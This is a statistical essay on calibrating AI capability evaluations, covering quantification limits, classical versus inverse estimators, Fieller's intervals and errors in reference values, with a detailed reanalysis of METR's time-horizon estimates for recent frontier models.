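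The variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent tasks. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points at a success rate of 50%, 1.5 points at 10% or 90%, and 0.5 points at 1% or 99%. A test might therefore seem most precise when a system fails or solves nearly every task.

For capability, the opposite is often true. Suppose the success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve as capability rises. The slope of that curve is p(1 − p)/w, where w measures how gradually it rises. Dividing the score's standard deviation by the slope gives

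standard error of the capability = w/√(n × p(1 − p)).

The standard error of the capability is smallest at a success rate of 50% and grows without limit as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. Scores scatter less near these extremes, but the curve relating success rate to capability flattens faster than the scatter shrinks. At 99%, the standard error is five times as large as at 50%.

### The upper quantification limit

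Scores flatten at the top of a test's range as the test runs out of hard tasks. This gives the test an upper quantification limit, which is the largest true capability that evaluators can estimate with a stated precision. Above this limit, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the capability estimate.

Suppose the invented test follows its straight line up to a capability of 70, and then bends smoothly towards a ceiling of 100:

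score = 100 − 34 × e^(−(capability − 70)/42.5).

The scatter stays at 4 points of score, and the evaluators know the curve exactly.

| True capability | Expected score | Slope | Standard error of the capability | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 0.80 | 5 | 7% |
| 99 | 83 | 0.40 | 10 | 10% |
| 122 | 90 | 0.24 | 17 | 14% |
| 145 | 94 | 0.14 | 29 | 20% |

The upper limit is about 99 at 10% precision and 145 at 20%. The lower limit at 10% precision, on a known curve, is 50, so the test measures capability to within 10% only over a twofold range. Some chemical methods cover a much wider range. *Aptamer-Based Multiplexed Proteomic Technology for Biomarker Discovery* (Gold, Ayers and colleagues, 2010) describes a blood test for 813 proteins that covers a ten-millionfold range of concentrations overall.

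Near the ceiling, the errors are also lopsided. A score of 94 corresponds to a capability of 144, while a score of 90 corresponds to 122 and a score of 98 to 190. At a perfect score, the estimate becomes infinite, so the evaluators can only give a lower bound. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is a result of this kind, even without the problem of remembered flaws. METR's time-horizon estimates, which describe the length of tasks an AI system can complete, have a comparable limit at about 16 hours.

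The upper limit is hard to calculate because it depends on the scatter near the ceiling. If the scatter were 4 points at a score of 50 and shrank towards the ceiling the way pass-or-fail noise does, the upper 10% limit would be about 155 instead of 99. Few evaluators have enough strong reference systems to know which figure is closer to the truth. Faulty tasks that no system can pass would lower both the ceiling and the limit.

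ICH avoids this kind of extrapolation by requiring the upper and lower limits to be the highest and lowest standards the laboratory has measured. By that rule, the invented test's upper limit would be 70, the capability of its strongest reference system. With the fitted line, its range for 10% precision would be only 55 to 70.

A chemist with a sample above the upper limit can dilute it, measure it again and multiply the result by the dilution factor. ICH requires laboratories to show that this works by diluting samples of known content and checking that the corrected results are close enough. Evaluators can't dilute an AI system in the same way. They could give it less time or fewer tools to bring its score back into range, but they would need evidence that these restrictions reduce the capability of different systems by the same known factor.

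Dilution also exposes the "hook effect", in which too much of a substance suppresses the signal and makes its concentration look lower than it is. Similarly, a very capable model could score below its ability if it refuses more tasks.

If many samples are above the upper limit, ICH tells laboratories to change the calibration range and validate the method again. AI evaluators would similarly have to add harder tasks and fit a new calibration curve, because the old one does not apply to the new test. They would also need reference systems strong enough to calibrate the upper end of the new test.

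### Scales without a true zero

Relative precision makes sense only if zero means that none of the quantity is present. The invented scale has such a zero by assumption, but many measures of AI capability do not. For instance, item response theory is a statistical method that places system ability and task difficulty on a single scale with an arbitrary zero. If a system has an ability of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, its relative error is 40%. Adding 3 to every ability and difficulty changes nothing about the systems or the tasks, but it reduces the relative error to 6%. For a system with an ability of zero, the relative error would be undefined.

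Relative standard error can be misleading even for a success rate, which has a true zero. If a system solves 98 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. That is 1.4% of the success rate but 70% of the 2% failure rate, so an evaluator who cares about how often the system fails has only a rough estimate.

On a scale with no true zero, evaluators can set a maximum standard error in the scale's own units and report the range of capabilities over which the test meets it. The choice of standard changes the range even on the invented scale, where the test meets an absolute standard of 5.5 points between capabilities of about 16 and 54 but meets the 10% relative standard only above 55. On a logarithmic scale, a constant error corresponds to a constant factor in the underlying quantity, so evaluators can report the factor. For example, a standard error of 0.3 on a natural-log scale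 corresponds to a factor of about 1.35 in either direction.

The maximum error should depend on the decision. *Urinary Iodine Quantification in Epidemiological Studies* calculated the smallest detectable difference, defined as twice the standard deviation, at each of the three concentrations that the World Health Organization uses as decision thresholds. Evaluators can do the same on any capability scale, even one without a true zero. At the invented threshold of 30, twice the standard error is 10.6 points.

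## Inverse prediction: from a score back to a capability

A calibration line predicts a score from a capability. If a system has a capability of 40, the invented test's line gives an expected score of 42, and the prediction band shows how far the actual score is likely to fall from that. After a real evaluation, the evaluators have the score of 42 and want to estimate the capability. Statisticians call this inverse prediction, or calibration.

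Using the fitted line to estimate capability from a score raises problems that predicting a score from capability does not. A system that scores 42 may be a weaker one that did unusually well on this proxy or a stronger one that did badly, and which is more likely depends partly on what kind of system the evaluators expected. They must also divide by an estimated slope, and if the true slope could be close to zero, the capability could be almost anything.

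### The classical and inverse estimators

Eisenhart (1939), in *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods*, regressed the score on the known quantity, as in any calibration, and then solved the fitted equation for that quantity. Statisticians now call the result the classical estimator. For the new system, it is

(score − a)/b = (42 − 10)/0.8 = 40.

In *Linear Statistical Calibration*, a thesis that reviews the early literature, Muhammad (1987) quotes Eisenhart's argument that a fit should minimise "deviations which actually represent error". A chemist knows what is in the standards, so the errors are in the instrument's readings.

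In 1967 the statistician R. G. Krutchkoff proposed swapping the variables. The evaluators regress capability on score and put the new score straight into the fitted equation. For the eight reference systems, this inverse estimator is

35 + 1.207 × (score − 38),

where 35 and 38 are the reference systems' average capability and average score. A score of 42 gives 39.8.

The two estimates are related by

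inverse estimate = x̄ + r² × (classical estimate − x̄),

where r is the correlation between capability and score among the reference systems. Because r² is below 1, the inverse estimator pulls every estimate towards the reference mean. In the invented test r² is 0.966, so the pull is only 3.4% of the distance. If the residual standard deviation were 12 instead of 4, r² would be 0.757, and a system with a score of 66 would get an estimate of 61.5 instead of 70. For dangerous capabilities this is an error in the wrong direction, since the new systems that cause most concern are usually stronger than the average reference system.

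### The dispute over the two estimators

Krutchkoff simulated both estimators and found that his, the inverse estimator, had the smaller mean squared error throughout the range of the standards. Other statisticians soon objected. With normal errors, the estimated slope can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the classical estimator has an infinite mean squared error, and any estimator with a finite one beats it on this measure. Avenhaus, Höpfinger and Jewell (1980), in *Approaches to Inverse Linear Regression*, report E. J. Williams's reply that the only unbiased estimator also has infinite variance, so a finite mean squared error was little reason to prefer Krutchkoff's estimator. Joseph Berkson showed that the inverse estimator does not converge to the true value as the data grow. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) found that Krutchkoff's conclusion holds only for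 small samples, and that the advantage shrinks when the analyst measures the unknown more than once.

The infinite variance is rarely a practical problem. In *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, Parker, Vining and colleagues studied instruments on NASA research aircraft and pointed out that a precise instrument's slope is about a hundred standard deviations from zero. The invented test's slope is 13 standard errors from zero. Parker and colleagues also simulated calibrations with standards between −1 and 1 and a true slope of 1. With a noise level of 0.1, which they consider borderline for an instrument, both methods gave 95% intervals about 0.62 wide at the ends of the range. With a noise level of 0.5, the classical intervals in one design averaged 6.5 wide, over three times the range, and the inverse intervals averaged 2.9. The invented test has a noise level of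 0.14 on the same scale, so the choice of estimator makes little difference for it.

The range where the inverse estimator does better depends on the measure. If the evaluators know the invented line exactly, the inverse estimator has the smaller mean squared error for true capabilities from about −3 to 73, which covers every reference system, but it reduces the typical error by at most 3%. It is more often the closer of the two estimates to the true capability only between about 24 and 46. Max Halperin used this second measure in 1970 and, according to Muhammad, considered the range where the inverse estimator does better to be trivially small.

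Bruce Hoadley, also in 1970, gave a Bayesian account of what the inverse estimator assumes. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the evaluators believe about the capability before they see the score, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. Hoadley found a prior for which the posterior mean is exactly the inverse estimate. It is a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, centred on the reference mean. With the eight reference systems, this prior gives a 50% probability that the new system's capability is between 13 and 57. After a score of 42, the 95% interval is 27 to 53, and the probability that the capability exceeds 30 is 94.6%. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) calls the prior somewhat unusual, since Hoadley chose it to produce this result, and notes that a Bayesian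 can use another.

Muhammad's own method makes the role of the prior easier to see. If the evaluators expect capabilities like the new system's to have a mean of μ and a variance of τ², the best linear estimate is

w × classical estimate + (1 − w) × μ, with w = b²τ²/(b²τ² + s²).

An infinite τ² gives the classical estimator, and setting μ and τ² to match the reference systems gives the inverse estimator. Krutchkoff's method is therefore reasonable when the new system is effectively a random draw from the population that supplied the reference systems, which a new frontier model is not. An evaluator who expected a capability of about 60, with a standard deviation of 20, would get an estimate of 41.2, on the opposite side of the classical estimate from the inverse estimate.

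Osborne (1991) reviewed the field in *Statistical Calibration*, and Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still described the debate as unresolved. For a threshold claim, the classical estimator has the practical advantage of leaving out prior expectations. Readers can then add their own, and a developer cannot pull the estimate down by choosing a set of weak reference systems.

### An approximate interval

To put an approximate interval around the estimate, the evaluators need its standard error. As for the quantification limit, they combine the new system's scatter with the errors in the line's height and slope, and divide by b:

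(s/b) × √(1 + 1/n + (estimate − x̄)²/S) = 5 × √(1 + 0.125 + 0.006) = 5.32.

With eight reference systems, the multiplier t for a two-sided 95% interval is 2.447, which gives an interval of 40 ± 13.0, or about 27 to 53. For a one-sided 95% bound, t is 1.943, which gives a lower bound of 40 − 10.3 = 29.7.

The lower bound is just under the threshold of 30 and the upper bound is 50.3, so the developer cannot claim that the system is above or below the threshold. A system with a capability of exactly 30 would score 42 or more about 5.5% of the time, and the new system would have cleared the threshold if it had solved 170 tasks instead of 168. An evaluator who treated the calibration line and its scatter as exactly known would have calculated a lower bound of 31.8 and claimed that the system was above the threshold.

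A more serious mistake is to use the interval for an average. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban, in *investr*, a paper on software for inverse prediction, distinguish the capability behind one observed score from the capability at which systems score 42 on average. The interval for the average excludes the new system's own scatter, so the 1 under the root disappears and the interval shrinks to about 36 to 44. That interval is right for converting a fixed cut-off into a capability, but it is far too narrow for a single system's score, and here it would wrongly put the system above the threshold.

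Estimates from the same calibration line also share its errors. Jensen and Ramirez (2009), in *Anomalies in the analysis of calibrated data*, found that this makes separate readings dependent and leads analysts to underestimate the variance. Suppose a laboratory averages the estimates for 20 new systems, all with capabilities near 40. Treating the estimates as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The correct figure is 2.1, because testing more systems averages out their individual scatter but not the error in the line.

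### Fieller's exact interval

The approximation works when the slope's error is small. E. C. Fieller's method, from the 1940s, needs no such condition. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits, explains how it avoids dividing by the slope. The evaluators take each possible capability x in turn and check whether the observed score is compatible with it. For the invented test, they keep every x for which

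(42 − 10 − 0.8x)² ≤ t² × s² × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S).

On a graph, this means drawing a horizontal line at a score of 42 and noting where it crosses the edges of the prediction band. The interval runs from 26.9 to 53.4 and is slightly longer on the upper side. The one-sided lower bound is still 29.7.

With good data, the two methods give almost the same interval. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban calibrated a field test for arsenic on 32 water samples. For a new reading of 3.0 micrograms per millilitre, the exact 90% interval was 2.6035 to 3.2587, and the approximate interval was 2.6040 to 3.2589.

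The difference becomes important when the slope is uncertain. The condition above is a quadratic inequality in x, and its solution depends on

g = t² × s²/(b² × S),

which is the square of t divided by the number of standard errors between the slope and zero. In the invented test, g is 0.036. When g is below 1, the solution is an ordinary interval. When g is above 1, the slope is not significantly different from zero, and the interval becomes unbounded.

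Suppose the evaluators had only four reference systems, with capabilities of 55, 60, 65 and 70, and fitted the same line with the same scatter. The slope would be only 2.2 standard errors from zero, while t for four systems is 4.30, so g would be 3.7. For a new system with a score of 60, Fieller's method would rule out nothing, because the line might be flat, in which case every capability would have the same expected score. For a score of 42, it would rule out only capabilities between 64 and 77. Values above 77 would remain because the data don't rule out a downward slope. If the evaluators assumed that more capable systems score higher, they could discard those values and conclude only that the capability is below 64.

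The approximate formula would still give a finite interval for the score of 42, from about −10 to 90. That interval includes the range that is inconsistent with the data and excludes higher values that are consistent with them.

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that researchers have avoided Fieller's method because its unbounded intervals look strange, though they are correct. Franz cites a theorem of Gleser and Hwang, by which any method that always gives finite intervals for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. An unbounded interval means that the reference systems do not show that the proxy tracks the capability at all. Adding reference systems over a wider range would help, but running the new system more times would not.

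Evaluators should report unbounded intervals when they get them. Franz warns that if a researcher publishes only the bounded ones, their confidence level is no longer 95% and can be arbitrarily low. An AI developer would create the same problem by trying several proxies and not reporting those with unclear slopes.

### Logistic curves

Pharmacologists have long used inverse prediction with S-shaped curves. They give groups of animals or cells different doses of a drug, fit a logistic curve to the responses, and use it to find the dose at which half respond. Time horizon estimates for AI systems use the same calculation, with task length in place of dose.

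The horizontal-line method works for any curve that keeps rising, though with a fitted curve the confidence level is only approximate. Suppose another invented test follows the curve

score = 100/(1 + e^(−(capability − 50)/10)),

which the evaluators know exactly, and that scores scatter around it by 4 points. To read a capability from a score, they calculate 50 + 10 × ln(score/(100 − score)). The approximate interval divides the scatter by the slope at the estimate, as it did for the straight line.

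| Score | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval | Interval from the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 47 to 53 | 47 to 53 |
| 90 | 72 | 63 to 81 | 65 to 88 |
| 95 | 79 | 63 to 96 | 69 upwards |

At a score of 90, the correct interval extends more than twice as far above the estimate as below it. At 95 it has no upper limit, because a system of any greater capability could plausibly score 95. The approximate interval stays symmetrical, so it shows neither effect.

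Greenwell and Schubert Kabban give a real example with nasturtium, a garden cress whose growth indicates how much of an agrochemical is in the soil. From the weights of three plants grown in the same soil, they estimated a concentration of 2.26, with a 95% interval of 1.77 to 2.97, compared with 1.69 to 2.84 from the symmetrical approximation. They also discuss the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by refitting the curve to many resampled versions of the data. If the analyst resamples only the calibration data, the interval is too narrow because it omits the scatter in the new measurements. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by resampling the reference systems but keeping the new system's score fixed.

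### Several proxies at once

If a new system takes two proxies, evaluators can combine the capability estimates from both. Suppose the second proxy follows the line 20 + 0.5 × capability, with a scatter of 5 points of score. That equals 10 points of capability, compared with 5 for the first proxy. If the evaluators know both lines exactly and a system's deviations on the two proxies are independent, they should weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. The first estimate then gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the standard error falls from 5 points with the first proxy alone to 4.5 with both.

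How much the second proxy improves the estimate depends heavily on whether the two proxies' deviations are independent. If they correlate at 0.5, the best weight for the second proxy is zero.

The proxies may also disagree, and Fieller's method extends to this case. For each candidate capability, the evaluators measure how many standard deviations it is from each proxy's own estimate, square the two distances and add them. They keep every candidate with a sum of at most 5.99 as compatible with both scores, because the sum at the true capability exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. The table shows the results when the first proxy gives an estimate of 40.

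| Second proxy's estimate | Weighted average | Capabilities compatible with both scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 29 to 51 |
| 50 | 42 | 32 to 52 |
| 60 | 44 | 37 to 51 |
| 70 | 46 | none |

The interval gets narrower as the proxies disagree more, until no capability is compatible with both. Someone who saw only the interval of 37 to 51 might therefore think the measurement was unusually precise. The standard interval around the weighted average does not show the disagreement either, because its width stays the same however much the proxies disagree.

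Evaluators should therefore check whether the two estimates agree before combining them. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √(25 + 100) = 11.2 points. A gap of 30 points would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the new system probably relates to these proxies differently from the reference systems. It may have memorised answers to one proxy or refused questions on the other. Averaging the estimates would hide the problem, so evaluators should report both and investigate the gap.

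Before the adjustment for refusals, two of Astra's four biology scores were above OpenAI's cut-offs and two were below. Without calibration curves, evaluators can't tell whether the proxies imply different levels of capability or some cut-offs are harder to reach than others.

*Exact Mean Squared Error Comparisons of the Inverse and Classical Estimators* proves that neither estimator is always better when several proxies are used. Climate scientists, who infer past climates from tree rings and other natural records, face the same choice. According to *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015), a common method for combining such records is equivalent to the inverse estimator with several proxies. Its estimates therefore shrink towards the average of the period with instrument records, which makes unusual past climates look more ordinary than they were. When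 the relationships are curved, the region of compatible values may be badly behaved even if the calculation behind it looks sound (Oman, 1988, *Confidence Regions in Multivariate Calibration*).

### Errors in the reference capabilities

Errors in the reference systems' capabilities flatten the fitted line, because they make the recorded capabilities more spread out than the true ones while the scores stay the same. On average, the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability ratio:

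variance of the true capabilities/variance of the recorded capabilities.

With the 5-point errors considered earlier, the ratio is 600/625 = 0.96, and the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.768.

Dividing by a slope that is too small pushes estimates away from the reference mean. For a score of 42, the estimate rises only from 40 to 40.2, because the new system is close to the mean. For a score of 66, it rises from 70 to 71.5. If the errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, the slope would be 0.58 and the estimate for a score of 66 would be 83.

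The errors affect the interval more than the estimate. Errors of 5 points would add apparent scatter and lower the new system's bound from 29.7 to about 25. A result that narrowly missed the threshold would then miss it clearly, and better measurements of the reference systems could change the verdict without further tests of the new system.

Krutchkoff's estimator treats capability as the quantity to predict, so random errors in the recorded capabilities make its slope noisier but don't flatten it. Berkson described another exception in 1950, for standards prepared to a nominal value. If a chemist aims for 10 micrograms and the true amounts scatter around 10, the slope isn't flattened either. This exception rarely helps AI evaluators, because they can't prepare systems to a nominal capability.

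Evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the scatter comes from errors in the reference capabilities. Leonard (2011), in *Estimating a bivariate linear relationship*, notes that when both variables have normal errors, the data do not determine the line without additional information. The data do limit the line to a range. If all the scatter around the invented line came from the scores, the slope would be 0.8 and the new system's estimate 40. If it all came from the reference capabilities, the slope would be 0.829 and the estimate 39.8, the same as Krutchkoff's. To narrow the range, evaluators could repeat some of the human studies to measure their error. Bolfarine and Cordani, in *Estimation of a Structural Linear Regression Model with a Known Reliability Ratio*, show how to estimate the slope when the reliability ratio, here the share of the variance in measured capabilities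 that is not due to error, is known.

Errors that all the reference systems share are harder to find. If the human studies overstated every capability by 10%, the reference systems would still lie close to a line. Every estimate from that line would be 10% too high, but the intervals in this section would be no wider.

### Beyond the reference range

Suppose a much stronger system scores 90 on the original invented test. The straight line gives an estimated capability of 100, well beyond the strongest reference system at 70, and Fieller's 95% interval is 84 to 121. But if scores bend towards a ceiling once capability passes 70, as in the earlier example of the upper quantification limit, a score of 90 corresponds to a capability of 122, which is outside the interval. The inverse estimate of 98 is even further from 122 than the estimate of 100.

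The eight reference systems cannot show whether the calibration curve bends above 70, however well it fits them below that score. In Muhammad's view, any calibration method relies on the implicit assumption that new values will lie within the range of the standards. New frontier models often fall outside that range.

Some claims do not require extrapolation. If the curve keeps rising, a score of 90 is strong evidence that the system's capability is above a threshold of 30, because even reference systems with a capability of 70 score only about 66. A claim that the same system is below a threshold of 130 depends entirely on the shape of the curve where nobody has measured it. Evaluators should report this result as "above 70" until they have stronger reference systems.

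A calibration can also become outdated within its original range. In *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration*, Rivers and Boone (2014) studied microwave radiometers, whose calibration drifts, and let the intercept and slope change gradually over time. The relation between an AI proxy and its target capability may also drift, for example if developers start training on tasks like those in the proxy. The old calibration line would then overstate what new systems can do. This is another reason to refresh the reference set, as PACE's developers recommend, although each new reference system needs a slow, direct measurement of the target capability.

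## Task time horizons as a case of inverse prediction

METR uses inverse prediction to estimate time horizons, which are among the most widely quoted results in AI evaluation. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which it is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR tests the system on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve that predicts its success rate from task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks correspond to a chemist's calibration standards, and the human times correspond to the known amounts in those standards. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

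### From test results to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from 79 families of similar tasks and take people from a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, so times of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable times and that METR relied on estimates instead. An AI usually attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

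In METR's model, an AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the AI's results most likely, separately for each AI. It divides the weight of each task by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

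Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, correspond to an h of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. With those values, the formula gives:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 90% | 19 minutes |
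| 99% | 20 seconds |

The ends of this table are extrapolations. The longest task in the suite is less than a quarter of 121 hours long, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Even the 80% horizon is not measured separately. METR (2026) points out that its curve has only two parameters, so an AI that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length.

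A 50% success rate can also average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% predicted by a statistical model that treated attempts as independent. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore add little precision.

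### The bootstrap interval

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It draws 79 task families at random, with replacement, from the 79 in the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each chosen family, and the attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. It refits the curve to each of many such samples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

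Redrawing whole families allows for the correlation between related tasks. The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and a rough calculation shows why. By the earlier formula for S-shaped curves, the natural logarithm of h has a standard error of 2/(β√n) when estimated from n independent tasks near the horizon. To get a 95% interval of a factor of two either way, METR would need about 90 such tasks with a slope of 0.6, or 32 with a slope of 1, even if it knew the slope exactly.

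The bootstrap covers only part of the uncertainty because it treats the human times as exact and assumes that success follows the logistic curve. The interval would not widen even if either assumption were badly wrong.

### Running out of long tasks

Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours in April 2026. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the suite provided little evidence of where its abilities ended. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

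The fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, the longest kind in the suite. To locate the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs much longer tasks that the AI nearly always fails, and the suite had none for Opus 4.6.

The few long tasks that an AI fails can then strongly influence the upper bound. Any given family is missing from 37% of bootstrap samples. Any three given families are all missing from nearly 5% of samples, which is more than the 2.5% whose estimates lie above the upper bound. If three families supplied most of the long failures, the upper bound would come from samples with hardly any evidence that the AI fails at long tasks.

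METR next tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. When METR published the result on 8 May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

That figure serves as an upper quantification limit, though METR did not call it one or say what precision it required. The rule for drug measurements, which sets the upper limit at the highest standard tested, would have allowed readings up to 30 hours. METR's lower figure is more sensible, since five tasks are too few to determine a curve. The result for Mythos Preview still supports a claim that its horizon on tasks like these exceeds eight hours, but not a claim that it is below 40 hours.

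Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, disputed that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph, arguing that the suite lacked hard enough tasks only for measuring 50% success and still had plenty for 80% or 95%. This is right about the 80% horizon, which was about four hours for Mythos Preview according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and so well within the suite's range. But METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so the lack of long tasks affects it too, and it depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does.

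### Changing the curve or the tasks

A mistake in its software prompted METR to publish a study in March 2026 of how much its results depended on choices in the analysis. Until 3 March, the software had penalised steep slopes. Such penalties are commonly used to stabilise a fit, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Under a logistic fit, better results can lower an AI's 50% horizon. In the same study, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. For an AI that succeeds on most of the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Changing the failures to successes made the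 curve steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours even as the 50% horizon fell.

METR tried about ten other ways to fit the data. Some used curves that allow occasional failures on easy tasks, and others, such as a rolling average, assumed no particular curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave lower 50% horizons than the standard fit.

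To compare the methods, METR left out one family at a time and predicted the results on it from the others. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with a single slope shared by all the AIs, because estimating a separate slope for each AI added more error from noise than it removed by fitting each one more closely. The shared-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% lower than the published figure.

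The choice of tasks mattered just as much. METR has made 34 of the 228 tasks public, so developers could in principle have trained on them. For most models, leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by 5–10%, and sometimes raised it. For Opus 4.6, leaving them out cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in its own simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, the longer horizon is not an error, but nearly five of the twelve hours come from a handful of similar tasks.

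METR notes that reasonable analysis choices generally leave the estimates inside their confidence intervals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval reflects how much the estimate might vary with a different draw of tasks, while most of the alternative analyses shift it in one direction. If a better curve lowers the estimate by 30%, the whole interval should move down too.

### Uncertain human times

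The lengths of the tasks that METR uses as calibration standards are not known very well. From tasks that several people completed, METR calculated that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For lengths that a researcher estimated, the factor was about four.

Errors in task length flatten METR's curve, just as errors in reference capabilities flatten a calibration line. This raises the 50% horizon of an AI whose horizon is close to the longest tasks in the suite, and lowers the 80% horizon of most AIs. The longest task lengths are also likely to be overestimates, since a task can rank among the longest partly because the people who attempted it were slow. When METR capped task lengths at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%.

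METR then used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added extra random noise to the human times, refitted the curve, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. The horizon tended to grow with the noise, roughly as

horizon with extra noise = observed horizon × e^(cλ),

where λ is the extra noise as a multiple of the noise already present and c is a constant fitted to the simulations. Setting λ to −1 estimates the horizon that METR would have found with perfect human times. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise raised the horizon by a little over half on average, so removing it lowers the estimate by 36%.

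The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. For the first three rows, the 80% figures and the shared-slope 50% figure are approximate.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all AIs | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 50 min |
| Standard curve, noise removed | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
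| One slope for all AIs, noise removed | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, noise removed | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

With the noise removed, the two curves nearly agree on the 50% horizon, so noise in the human times may have caused much of their disagreement. But SIMEX extrapolates beyond the available data, and individual simulations with doubled noise ranged from no change to a rise of 150%. METR could not rule out a true correction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

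*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later pseudonymous reanalysis from 29 November, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, and the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. Carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Nobody has shown that the correction for failures can simply be multiplied by METR's own correction, but if it can, Opus 4.6's horizon would be roughly 10 to 11 hours, not far from the published figure.

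Errors that affect every task alike matter more. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than intended, by as much as people typically differ from one another, all the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin similarly complains that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of people. METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its testers lack the background an employee would have on each task. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. A horizon in hours therefore refers to a particular kind of worker, and anyone who sets a threshold in hours should specify which kind.

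### A bend in the scale

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data for 26 AIs. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, called a spline, which can bend but never turn downwards:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Each AI has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all AIs. METR said in January that a spline would probably be an improvement, but that it wanted a method people could easily understand. When it later tried splines, it fitted a separate one to each AI, and they predicted no better than the simple curve. A single spline shared by all the AIs can be fitted to far more data.

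A second version of the model uses item response theory, which places ability and difficulty on one scale. Each task has its own difficulty, which f predicts only on average. Tasks in the same family share part of their deviation from the prediction, and repeated attempts at a task can be correlated.

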